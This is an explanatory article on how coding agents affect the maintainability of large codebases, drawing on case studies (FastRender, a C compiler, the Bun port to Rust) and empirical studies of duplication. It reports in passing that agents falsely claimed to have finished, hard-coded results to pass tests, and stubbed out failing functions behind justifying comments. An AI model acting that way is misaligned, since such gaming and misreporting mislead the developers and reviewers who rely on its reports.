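# Coding agents and the maintainability of large codebases: duplicated code, weak tests and lost human understanding

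## What makes a codebase maintainable?

Maintainability is how easily and safely programmers can understand, correct and extend existing code. Large programs stay in use and keep changing for years, so much of their lifetime cost depends on it. Since 2025, programmers have handed a growing share of the work to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until their output marks the task as finished. Some programmers and researchers report that agents duplicate functions, add needless layers, write weak tests and leave behind projects that nobody understands. Others have investigated and found little harm. The following example of a small job in a large project introduces most of the terms needed to follow the dispute.

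### A change to the delivery fee

An imaginary online shop in the Netherlands offers free delivery on orders of €50 or more. The shop applies this threshold to list prices, so a customer who buys €60 of goods with a €15 discount pays €45 and still gets free delivery. The owner wants to apply it to the price of the goods after discounts instead. The request fits in one sentence, but the shop's codebase (all its source code, tests and documents, with the history of their changes) has 400,000 lines.

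The programmer first has to find the rule. A search for "delivery" brings up several hundred lines about address forms, warehouse labels and confirmation emails, and somewhere among them this function, a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result:

```python
def delivery_fee(order):
    if order.country != "NL":
        return 15
    if order.total >= 50:
        return 0
    if order.customer.is_member:
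        return 0
    return 5
```

These eight lines don't show whether `order.total` is the sum before or after the discount, so the programmer looks at the code that creates the shop's orders and learns that it is the list price. Another file already has a function called `discounted_total`, which subtracts discount codes and also handles three-for-two offers, which the shop records separately. That function is an abstraction, meaning a function, class or layer that hides detail behind a simpler interface so that other code can reuse it. Programmers can call it without knowing that three-for-two offers exist, but one who never finds it will write `order.total - order.discount` by hand and get those orders wrong.

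Using `discounted_total`, the programmer can make the edit in one line. It is harder to find everything that depends on the old behaviour. The checkout calls `delivery_fee`, but so does the program that reprints old invoices, which the owner's request did not mention. The shop never stored the fee, so that program recalculates it each time. After the edit, a reprinted invoice for last year's €60 order shows a €5 charge that the customer never paid. This is a regression, meaning that a later change broke behaviour that used to work. To prevent it, the programmer must make the function take the order's date into account or start storing the fee.

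A test can catch this. It is a short program that runs a piece of the code and compares the outcome with a known right answer:

```python
def test_reprint_keeps_old_fee():
    order = Order(date="2025-03-01", country="NL",
                  total=60, discount=15, customer=guest)
    assert reprint_invoice(order).delivery_fee == 0
```

The last line is the assertion, which states what the result must be. This test fails within minutes of the edit, but without it a customer or an accountant may be the first to notice the error. Test suites differ a lot in how much they catch. One measure is the mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that a suite detects.

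The programmer then submits the work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can check before anyone merges it into the shared code. Submitting it also starts continuous integration, a system that automatically builds and tests the whole project at each change. The reviewer sees the changed lines, the programmer's explanation and the test results, but doesn't see the code that the programmer should have changed and didn't.

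### Copies, layers and branches

The shop has two such places. A code clone is code that repeats other code, either in its text or only in what it does, and the shop has one of each. Years ago somebody pasted `delivery_fee` into the screen that staff use for telephone orders. The mobile app has a function called `shippingCost`, which a different programmer wrote from scratch in a different language. It works in cents and checks whether the sum is over 4999. A search for the threshold line finds the pasted copy but not `shippingCost`, which a tool that compares text would also miss. Somebody has to notice that the two functions give the same answers, either by reading both or by running them on the same orders.

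If the programmer changes only the original, the app promises free delivery but the checkout still adds €5. Likewise, a programmer may fix a fault in one copy and close the report while the other copy keeps failing. From the outside, a shop with three fee functions behaves the same as a shop with one until the rule changes.

The usual remedy is to keep one function and have everything else call it, but repetition is not always a mistake. Suppose the shop also charges €5 for returns, waived above €50, using nearly identical code. The delivery and return fees are separate business decisions that currently happen to match. If a programmer merges the code, the next change to delivery fees will silently change the return fee too. Whether to merge clones depends on whether they ought to change together, which a programmer cannot determine from the code alone.

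Needless layers also make code harder to read and change. A shop's checkout might call a `DeliveryFeeService`, which calls a `FeePolicyProvider`, which calls a `DefaultFeePolicy`, which finally calls `delivery_fee`. Whoever wrote this expected many fee policies, but the shop has only one. Anyone looking for the rule has to open four files to find a single `if` statement. If `delivery_fee` later needs the order's date, every layer has to pass it along. Sooner or later, a programmer in a hurry puts the date check in a middle layer instead. This splits the rule across two files, and code that calls `delivery_fee` directly gets the wrong fee.

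The inside of a function can also become hard to work with. The usual measure of this is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function. For simple code, this is one plus the number of branches. `delivery_fee` has three `if` lines, so it scores four. The four paths are a foreign order, a Dutch order over the threshold, a smaller Dutch order from a member, and a smaller Dutch order from anyone else. The formal definition uses a diagram of the function, with a box for each step, including a final exit, and an arrow for each possible move from one step to the next. The complexity is the number of arrows minus the number of boxes plus two, here 10 − 8 + 2 = 4.

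That definition counts only independent routes. Two `if` blocks in a row, neither of which exits early, allow four routes, but the complexity is three because the fourth route only recombines branches that the other three already include.

A complexity of four is nothing to worry about, but the shop will want a surcharge for furniture, another for the Wadden Islands and an exception in December. Each adds one more `if` and looks harmless in its own pull request. At a complexity of forty, a programmer who wants to change one rule must work out which of the others run before it. The number is only a rough guide, because a flat list of forty countries scores as badly as forty tangled exceptions but is far easier to read.

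### Technical debt

The programmer is short of time and changes all three fee functions by hand instead of merging them. Programmers call the result technical debt, future work created by choosing a quick solution now. Ward Cunningham introduced the phrase in a 1992 conference report on WyCash, a large financial application. His list of *Papers, Talks and Position Statements* describes it as a metaphor for code consolidation. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes Cunningham's line: "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt." In his account, the loan is the time a team gains by shipping code that is not quite right, and the interest is the time it later spends working around that code. A rewrite repays the loan, and a little debt is useful as long as the team repays it promptly.

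For the shop, the interest is the extra hour that each change to the fee rule takes, and the principal is the afternoon it would take to merge the three functions. If the rule changes every month, merging them soon saves more time than it takes. If the rule never changes again, the shop loses no time by leaving them alone, whereas a bank loan would still accrue interest. *Technical Debt*, a page on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues that the metaphor is also misleading because it makes shortcuts look more worthwhile than they are. Shortcuts speed up delivery only until the poor design starts to slow the team down, which the page says happens within weeks rather than months.

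Cunningham returned to the debt metaphor in a 2009 talk and tied it to understanding. He argued that if programmers keep adding features without reorganising the program to reflect what they have learned about those features, the program eventually contains no understanding and work on it slows to a stop. A newer term, comprehension debt, describes the gap between the code a team has accepted and the code its members can explain and safely change.

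### How a coding agent does the same job

A coding agent that receives the delivery request follows many of the same steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes them for Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that runs on the programmer's own machine. The model works within a harness, which is the set of tools, instructions and automatic checks that surround an agent and give it feedback. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, the permissions and working folder, any instructions the user has written down, and finally the request. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a command that searches every file for "delivery", the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model responds with a message to the user instead.

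In the shop, the agent might search the code, open the file with `delivery_fee` and the file that defines an order, edit the threshold line and run the tests. If the invoice test fails, the agent reads the failure, edits again, reruns the tests and reports that the threshold now applies after discounts. A turn can include hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. The basic loop stops when the model sends a message instead of asking for another tool, and no separate step checks whether the job is finished. Running the tests is also a tool call, which the model may or may not request.

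Everything the agent reads takes up space in the context window, which is limited to the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model can handle in one call, including its own output. At roughly ten tokens a line, the shop's code is about four million tokens, and an agent making a one-line change opens only a small part of it. The agent sends everything it has opened to the model again at every later step. Caching reduces the cost, because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one and the provider can reuse the earlier computation. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the full history with a shorter stand-in.

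A colleague who has worked at the shop for five years might remember that the mobile app has its own fee function, but an agent in a new conversation has only the project's written instructions and whatever it finds by searching.

### How much agents do at the end of 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon to track the size of job that agents can handle. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on most of the tasks and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.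 The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The tasks in METR's standing suite are self-contained and well specified. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. Because the tasks are self-contained, they also don't involve forgotten copies of code elsewhere, such as in a mobile app.

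Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reports the statement, notes that nobody has measured the share across the industry. Pichai's figure covers all AI-generated code, so the share that agents wrote may be smaller.

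Use of agents is growing quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed Codex usage data in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once. Over the same months, there was a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual users who handed over at least one job that the paper estimates would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

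## What happened when agents built whole projects?

Early in 2026, engineers at two AI companies gave agents jobs that took far longer than a working day. At Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, Wilson Lin had them write a browser engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into text and pictures on the screen. At Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini had them write a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a processor can run. Both published the code, so outsiders could read it and judge how hard it would be to maintain.

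### FastRender

The browser engine, FastRender, began as Lin's side project in late 2025. *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several failed attempts to organise the work. A single agent, repeatedly prompted to continue, soon lost track and kept saying it had finished. Lin then tried a group of agents with equal roles, which shared one file recording who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and many held the lock too long or never released it. Twenty agents did about as much work as one to three would have. They also chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts.

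Giving agents separate roles worked better. In the first version, a planner set out the work, an executor took charge of the plan and handed out tasks, workers wrote the code, and a judge decided after each round whether to run another. In the final version, a root planner covers the whole project and writes no code. It splits the project among subplanners, which can split their shares further. Each worker takes one task, edits its own copy of the codebase and sends a written report, including any concerns, to the planner that requested the task. Lin removed the judge to keep the system simple, although Cursor's January announcement still described one. He also removed an integrator, an agent that checked everything before merging it, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

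This arrangement is fast, but the workers know nothing about the larger system or each other, and at least once they duplicated effort. *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), describes how one agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, while other agents were still writing the project's own. The agent explained that it needed to unblock itself and that somebody could remove QuickJS later.

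Lin also let agents commit broken code. A commit is a saved set of changes, and many teams require each one to leave the project working. When Lin required this, a single typo could halt all work, because many agents dropped their own tasks to fix it and interfered with each other's fixes. Without the requirement, the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady because some agent soon fixed each error. He suggests that before a release, an agent should take a snapshot of the code and repair it on a separate "green" branch.

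Cursor announced the browser on 14 January 2026 without pointing readers to a working version. Two days later, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly, and Cursor had merged recent pull requests while continuous integration was failing. Lin, posting on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, replied that the team had fixed the build errors and that the failing check was not a standard one. By 19 January the repository had build instructions. Willison (2026) followed them and reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the resulting browser displayed Google's home page and his own blog legibly, with some obvious glitches.

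The agents probably did try to compile the code, although embedding-shapes guessed in the post that they never had. In a later run that Lin demonstrated to Willison, agents used the Rust compiler's checks. FastRender, like the other large projects in this section, is written in Rust, a programming language with an unusually strict compiler. At 1,000 commits an hour, a hundred commits cover six minutes of work, too little to show that the project had never compiled. But Cursor did publish a broken version, which it could have avoided by following Lin's own advice about a clean snapshot.

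### How big was it, and how hard to change?

Reports of FastRender's size vary about threefold. Cursor's announcement gave more than 1 million lines in 1,000 files. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, gave more than 3 million lines in thousands of files, in a post quoted by the Hacker News commenter nindalf. About two weeks after the announcement, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) put it at roughly 1.6 million lines of Rust.

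The agents kept adding code, which may explain some of the rise from 1 million to 1.6 million lines. It can't explain Truell's figure, which dates from the same week as the announcement. Truell's file count also differs from the announcement's, so the two counts probably covered different things. One may have included files that the other left out, such as the copies of outside libraries that the agents modified, or the published web standards that the repository links to, which arrive as extra files in a full download. None of the three figures comes with a counting method, so the most useful is 1.6 million lines of Rust, the only one that names a language.

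Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) is the most systematic inspection of the code. The company ran FastRender through Sigrid, a code analysis tool it sells. Sigrid examines the structure of code without running it and compares the results with those of tens of thousands of other systems. FastRender scored 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. The largest parts, which handle JavaScript, page layout and styling, scored poorly, while some smaller parts scored well. FastRender scored 2.1 out of 5 for architecture, meaning how cleanly the system divides into components that people can change separately.

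The company aims for four stars in a new system. It estimates that a change to FastRender would take about four times as long as a comparable change to a four-star codebase. It derived this estimate from the rating and didn't time any programmers or agents making changes. The company also has an obvious interest in finding that AI-written code needs inspection, but it used the same model that it applies to its customers' systems, and the score is too low for a modest bias to explain.

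Cursor had presented FastRender as an experiment, and its poor structure matters less if agents can repair it. Lin gives some reason to think they can. The first simple version of the browser had an architecture that could not support a full one, which Lin blames on the original instructions. A later run split the code into many self-contained packages, which broke the project badly, but the agents got it working again within a few days. Software Improvement Group doubts that agents can maintain a codebase like this, because current models struggle when responsibilities are tangled and tests are sparse. It also rejects the idea of generating a new browser every week. By one estimate, the experiment used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices, and each new version would need its own security review.

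Annoyed by the publicity for FastRender, embedding-shapes built a much smaller browser before the end of January, personally directing a single Codex agent for three days. It had 20,000 lines of Rust, about an eightieth of Willison's figure for FastRender. It used no outside Rust libraries but relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison opened his blog in it and found nearly everything in the right place, though an image was missing. He called the code "pretty readable".

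The two browsers differ too much to establish that one person steering one agent writes better code than thousands of agents left alone. FastRender's agents were attempting far more, including a JavaScript engine, and Lin was mainly studying how agents coordinate. Nobody ran the small browser through Sigrid, either. But the small browser does show that a program can display ordinary pages with far fewer than a million lines, so FastRender's size is a poor measure of what its agents achieved.

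### Carlini's C compiler

In February, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a simpler arrangement. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on one codebase for two weeks without a planner. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session, with an empty context window, whenever the last one ended, and each chose whatever seemed the most obvious next job. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

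Carlini also used locks, and these worked. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, Git, the program that stores the project's history, rejected the change, and that agent had to choose a different task. When an agent finished a task, it merged its work with the other agents' and deleted the file. Carlini's locks probably worked where Cursor's failed because each task had its own lock, so agents rarely had to wait for each other, and because Git enforced the rule instead of leaving it to the agents.

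Carlini gave some agents standing jobs. He had noticed that code from language models "frequently re-implements existing functionality", so one agent found and merged duplicates like those the online shop had accumulated over years. He doesn't report how many it removed or how many remained. Another agent reviewed the design as an experienced Rust programmer might and restructured the code, and others worked on speed and documentation.

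The agents could easily share the work while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate small tests, because each could take a different one. The Linux kernel was harder to divide up because it is one enormous program, and all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini therefore used GCC, a long-established C compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled that selection correctly. If it failed, the script switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again until it had found where the fault lay. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files. This search missed some faults that appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so Carlini had to add a method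 for finding such pairs.

Near the end, the agents began to break existing features almost every time they added a new one. Carlini responded by building a continuous integration system with stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking working code. Such a system protects only behaviour covered by tests. When Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes still frequently broke existing features. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

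The compiler had substantial limitations. It passed 99% of most test suites, but it couldn't build every program, and the programs it did build ran more slowly than GCC's output with all optimisations turned off. It also relied on GCC to compile a small piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors. Carlini judged the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near the work of an expert.

A more qualified critic, Chris Lattner, soon reviewed the compiler. He created LLVM, a set of compiler components that many languages use, and the C compiler Clang. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, calls the result a "competent textbook implementation", of the sort that a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project. He was impressed that the agents kept a sensible architecture across all the subsystems and documented it well, but the mistakes worried him more. Several design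 choices seemed intended to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem, and he expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite. Its list of reported bugs appeared to support this. Ben's Bites' *Claude's C Compiler shows AI elevates the role of human judgment*, a newsletter's summary of the review, says more bluntly that the compiler "hard codes things to pass tests".

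Hard-coding like this hurts maintainability as well as correctness. If the online shop's fee function returned the right answer only for the orders in its tests, the next programmer would have to replace it before extending it. Lattner's is one expert's view, without a score, but he knows how a good compiler is structured internally, and a general tool like Sigrid can't assess that.

### Did newer models do better?

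Carlini had given the same job to earlier models, which provides the closest thing to a fair comparison. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but its compiler couldn't compile any real large project. Opus 4.6's compiler could compile Linux. These results only show how well the compilers worked, and Carlini doesn't compare how readable their code was.

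*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another C compiler, jcc, which agents wrote from scratch in 123 hours. The compiler passed all 220 cases in one test suite and 32 of 36 in another. An agent also accidentally committed a 74,107-line dump of compiler output, which is another reason to be wary of line counts.

One success of this kind proves that agents can do a job, but not how often they would fail, because companies choose which experiments to publish and the people running them keep adjusting the harness until it works. Browsers and compilers are also unusual in having detailed public standards, large test suites and existing programs to compare against, whereas the owner of the online shop supplied a single sentence. And a new program has no users who depend on it and has not yet gone through the later changes, when poor maintainability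 starts to cost money.

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner set out to port Bun, a program he had created and people already used, from Zig to Rust, which meant translating the code while keeping its behaviour the same. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, installs packages and runs tests, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Zig leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory by hand, and Bun suffered from crashes and memory leaks as a result. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that about 64 agents, mostly running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days at a cost of around $165,000. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so Sumner was testing his employer's product.

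Sumner prepared more carefully than either of the earlier experimenters. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and the agents followed the resulting guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults, seeing only the changes and not the writer's reasoning. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, when the agents started putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that didn't compile, and adding long comments to excuse their workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

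As with FastRender, the agents were free to commit code that didn't work. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outsider's analysis of the project's history, found a median gap of nine seconds between commits, far too short for the agents to have compiled each one. After the first draft, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through. But Sumner merged the port only after Bun's entire existing test suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. That suite has more than a million assertions and is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without any changes to the tests.

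Nineteen regressions got past it anyway. In one, the agents had translated a Zig check into an almost identical-looking Rust check. Rust removes that kind of check, along with any code inside it, from the version that users receive. The check contained a step that the program needed, so a feature for reloading web pages worked for Bun's developers but broke for some users. In another, an agent had filled in a temporary value and left a comment to replace it later. Nobody replaced it, so the number of file names Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Sumner's team fixed all nineteen, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Since June, Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code, its coding agent.

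Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust the test suite to catch faults in a million lines of unreviewed Rust when it had missed so many in the Zig code. Liu (2026), another developer, objects that no human has read the whole codebase and that passing tests cover only known behaviour. Sumner did read a lot of the code beside the original, but doesn't claim to have read it all. Kelley has a stake in the matter, since Bun had just abandoned his language, but his objection has merit. The tests were a good check on whether the translation preserved the behaviour they covered, but they revealed little about anything else. The nineteen regressions include only those that people had noticed by early July.

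Outsiders also looked for places where the new code bypasses Rust's protection. A programmer can mark a block of Rust as "unsafe", which lets it do things that the compiler cannot verify, such as calling a library in C. A count quoted in the forum thread *AI and Rust triggers* found 10,428 of these blocks. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 and estimated that about 9,300 could be removed. It also listed functions that Bun had labelled as safe although they could still corrupt memory. The old version had the same risks, but they were harder to find because Zig has no "unsafe" label.

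Bun is a better result than FastRender or the C compiler in that it works well enough for many people to rely on it. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the newer model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also credits an extremely thorough test suite and an engineer who knew the codebase very well.

The port is even weaker evidence of whether newer models write more maintainable code. The agents followed the original's structure almost line by line so that people who knew the old code would recognise the new. Sumner says he and his team find the new code very similar. If so, it also has the old code's faults, and Kelley considered the Zig version "hacks on top of hacks" long before any agent worked on it. None of these critics gave the Rust code a rating that can be compared with FastRender's 1.3.

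Two later projects have the same limitation, since both started from working programs whose design the agents could copy. Anthropic reports that one of its managers used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. In September, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) described a port of GitHub's own coding agent to 800,000 lines of Rust, which GitHub could not have afforded before agents.

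## Do agents duplicate code and add needless layers in real repositories?

People usually ask an agent to fix a bug or add a small feature, and rarely to build a browser or a compiler. The agent then works in a project that already has thousands of functions, which it may or may not use. Developers who work this way have made two opposing complaints, that agents duplicate existing code and that they add needless layers.

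Jocelyn Qiaochu Chen, who teaches at New York University and researches program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs), spent two weeks building a Python program that analyses other code. Chen worked 15 hours a day or more, mostly with Claude Code and the Opus 4.5 model, and described the experience in a post called *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*. The agent did very well on concrete tasks but tended to avoid reading or changing large parts of the codebase. Chen warns that a project can easily reach 2,000 lines of Python before anyone realises that most of them repeat what other code already does. When Chen told the agent to reproduce one script's behaviour in another, it sometimes left parts out, which often caused bugs.

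Merz (2026) complains in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase* that agents add needless layers. Merz works at a large technology company that expects its programmers to generate all their code with AI. In Merz's experience, agents often write two or three helpers (small functions that each do part of a job) where one would be enough. They also apply the rule "don't repeat yourself" so rigidly that people find the code harder to debug.

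A single change can both share too little code, as Chen's agent did, and split it too finely, as Merz's agents did. In the online shop, for example, an agent might write three new functions, `get_discount`, `subtract_discount` and `final_price`, to work out the discounted price, even though one function would be enough and `discounted_total` already existed.

Neither developer counted the faults, and people whose agents cause no trouble have less reason to write about them. Carlini gave one agent the ongoing job of merging duplicates in the C compiler, which suggests that Chen's experience was not unique, but that too was a single project. To find out how common these faults are, researchers have examined thousands of changes that agents made to public projects.

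Many of these studies use the same dataset, AIDev. It contains pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. These studies therefore describe much weaker agents than today's.

### Functions that repeat existing behaviour

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) expected most of the duplicates agents produce to be like the shop's `shippingCost`, which repeats what another function does but not its text. To find these, they listed every function in a project as it stood before a pull request, then used CodeSage-Large, a model trained on code, to turn each function into a vector, a long list of numbers. Functions that do similar jobs should get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which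 is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A second tool filtered out functions that had only been moved or renamed, since these would look like perfect duplicates. For each remaining new function, the researchers found the most similar existing one. The highest of these similarities became the pull request's score. If an agent adds two functions whose closest matches score 0.35 and 0.82, the pull request scores 0.82. They used the worst case because a single rewritten core function can cause trouble later.

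This takes a lot of computing, so they ran it only on crewAI, the project with the most pull requests in AIDev. Across 617 pull requests, the average score was 0.2867 for agents, 1.87 times the human average of 0.1532. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

Agents and humans scored almost the same on more familiar measures. In a broader set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents added 23.8 lines per changed file and humans added 23.0. Only 11 of about 22,300 file changes had a cyclomatic complexity score of ten or more, and humans wrote six of them.

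The redundancy score also tends to be higher for larger additions, because a pull request with ten new functions has ten chances of a high score. Both averages are surprisingly low for a measure that picks the best match in an entire project. Perhaps pull requests that add no functions count as zero, although the researchers don't say so. In that case, part of the gap may only mean that agents add functions more often. The researchers describe a manual check of just ten results. They also didn't limit the sample to merged changes, so some of the redundant code may never have entered the project. For these reasons, 1.87 isn't a reliable general rate of duplication. But the finding fits Chen's account, and agents also often failed to reuse code in the benchmark *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026).

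Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on the broader set. Most comments were neutral for both groups. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on human work showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They conclude that agents' code looks plausible enough for reviewers to miss the repetition. They may be right, but they didn't test whether the most repetitive pull requests received the friendly comments. The emotions may also differ because reviewers have less reason to get angry with a program than with a colleague.

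### Repeated lines and growing complexity

Tools that compare text can search many projects with far less effort. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube, a program that checks code against a long list of rules, on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new problem. The most common, with 212 cases, was a repeated string literal, meaning the same fixed text, such as an error message, appears in several places. Overly complex functions came second with 157. Duplicate lines stayed below 3% for every agent.

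Most of the repetition this study counted was fairly harmless, such as repeated error messages, which do far less harm than a repeated fee rule. The study also didn't compare the agents' fixes with human ones, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of whole projects. It examines what happens after developers adopt Cursor. The researchers identified 806 adopting projects by a settings file that tells Cursor's agent how to behave, and used the date the file first appeared as the date of adoption. They matched these projects with 1,380 others that never added the file but had similar activity in the preceding months. They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters over the same period, so anything that affects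 all GitHub projects equally cancels out.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. SonarQube's warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. The researchers measured cognitive complexity, which resembles cyclomatic complexity but gives extra weight to nested branches. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, which could easily be due to chance.

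A bigger codebase has more warnings and more complexity simply because it has more code. When He and colleagues accounted for each project's growth in a second model, the effect on warnings disappeared, but projects that adopted Cursor still had about 9% more complexity. Cursor's users seem to have produced more code, with the usual number of warnings for its size but somewhat more complexity.

The second model links higher complexity to slower work later, but complexity rose by only 42% and would have to triple to cancel out Cursor's effect on speed. The researchers suspect that work slowed because many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Consistent with this, output remained higher in months when developers were still editing the settings file. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and the data end in August 2025. A company with compulsory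 reviews and newer agents might see a different pattern.

GitClear, a company that sells measurements of programmers' work, reports a much larger rise in duplication. With GitKraken, it analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication, defined as any run of five or more repeated lines, rose by 81% compared with the years before AI. Moved code fell by 70%. GitClear treats this as a sign of less reuse, because programmers often have to move a function before other code can share it. Changes to code more than a year old fell by 74%.

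GitClear has a commercial interest in managers worrying about such figures, because it offers in *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* to help teams generate the same data about themselves. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and its chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that the growth in duplication had slowed, a statement that is unlikely to help its sales.

The bigger problem is that GitClear compares one period with another, without a group of similar projects that avoided AI. Only about a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted. If the 81% is a rise in the rate per commit, all commits are the same size and the other three-quarters didn't change, the AI-assisted commits would need to contain more than four times as much duplication as commits did before (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 1.81). Perhaps they do, or perhaps programmers use AI in many commits that GitClear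 doesn't recognise as AI-assisted. But the types of project and the people working on them may also have changed since 2023.

The figures for moved code need similar care. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* lists an earlier report in which moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10%, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. Much of that period came before coding agents were common, although programmers already had simpler AI tools that completed lines and functions. Moved code is also measured as a share of all changes, so its percentage falls when programmers add more new code, even if they move as much as before.

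He and colleagues' duplication result, which does have a comparison group, is much smaller than GitClear's, but the two are compatible. SonarQube usually ignores repetition shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens, so it misses many of the short copies that GitClear counts. He and colleagues also measured duplication across each whole codebase, so years of older code dilute any change. Agents could be adding many short copies without moving the overall figure much.

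Private code might differ from open source, but there is little public evidence about it. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) reports that AI-generated code in large companies scores lower on maintainability than human code, and that the gap widens as codebases grow. It also estimates that only 1.9% of those companies' production code is AI-generated. Software Improvement Group has the same commercial interest in these findings as in its FastRender rating.

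### What happens after merging

If agents' code were very badly designed, developers might soon have to revert, repair or rewrite it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 37,623 pull requests, including 4,027 written by humans, and followed merged changes for 90 days. Developers reverted 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate.

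The good result for Codex may be due more to the projects than to the agent. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests, but those repositories supplied only 9,750 pull requests from all the agents combined. The revert rate for Codex covers 17,756 merged changes, so at least 8,000 of them came from projects with no human baseline. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, so some of the reverts counted may have undone somebody else's change to that file.

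Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, instead looked for later repairs to 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones from the same popular projects. For each, they searched the next 30 days for a fix that edited at least one of the same files. A fix may edit the same file by coincidence, so they used a language model to classify whether each one repaired the earlier change. A researcher checked a sample by hand and found that 90% of the repairs the model had identified were genuine.

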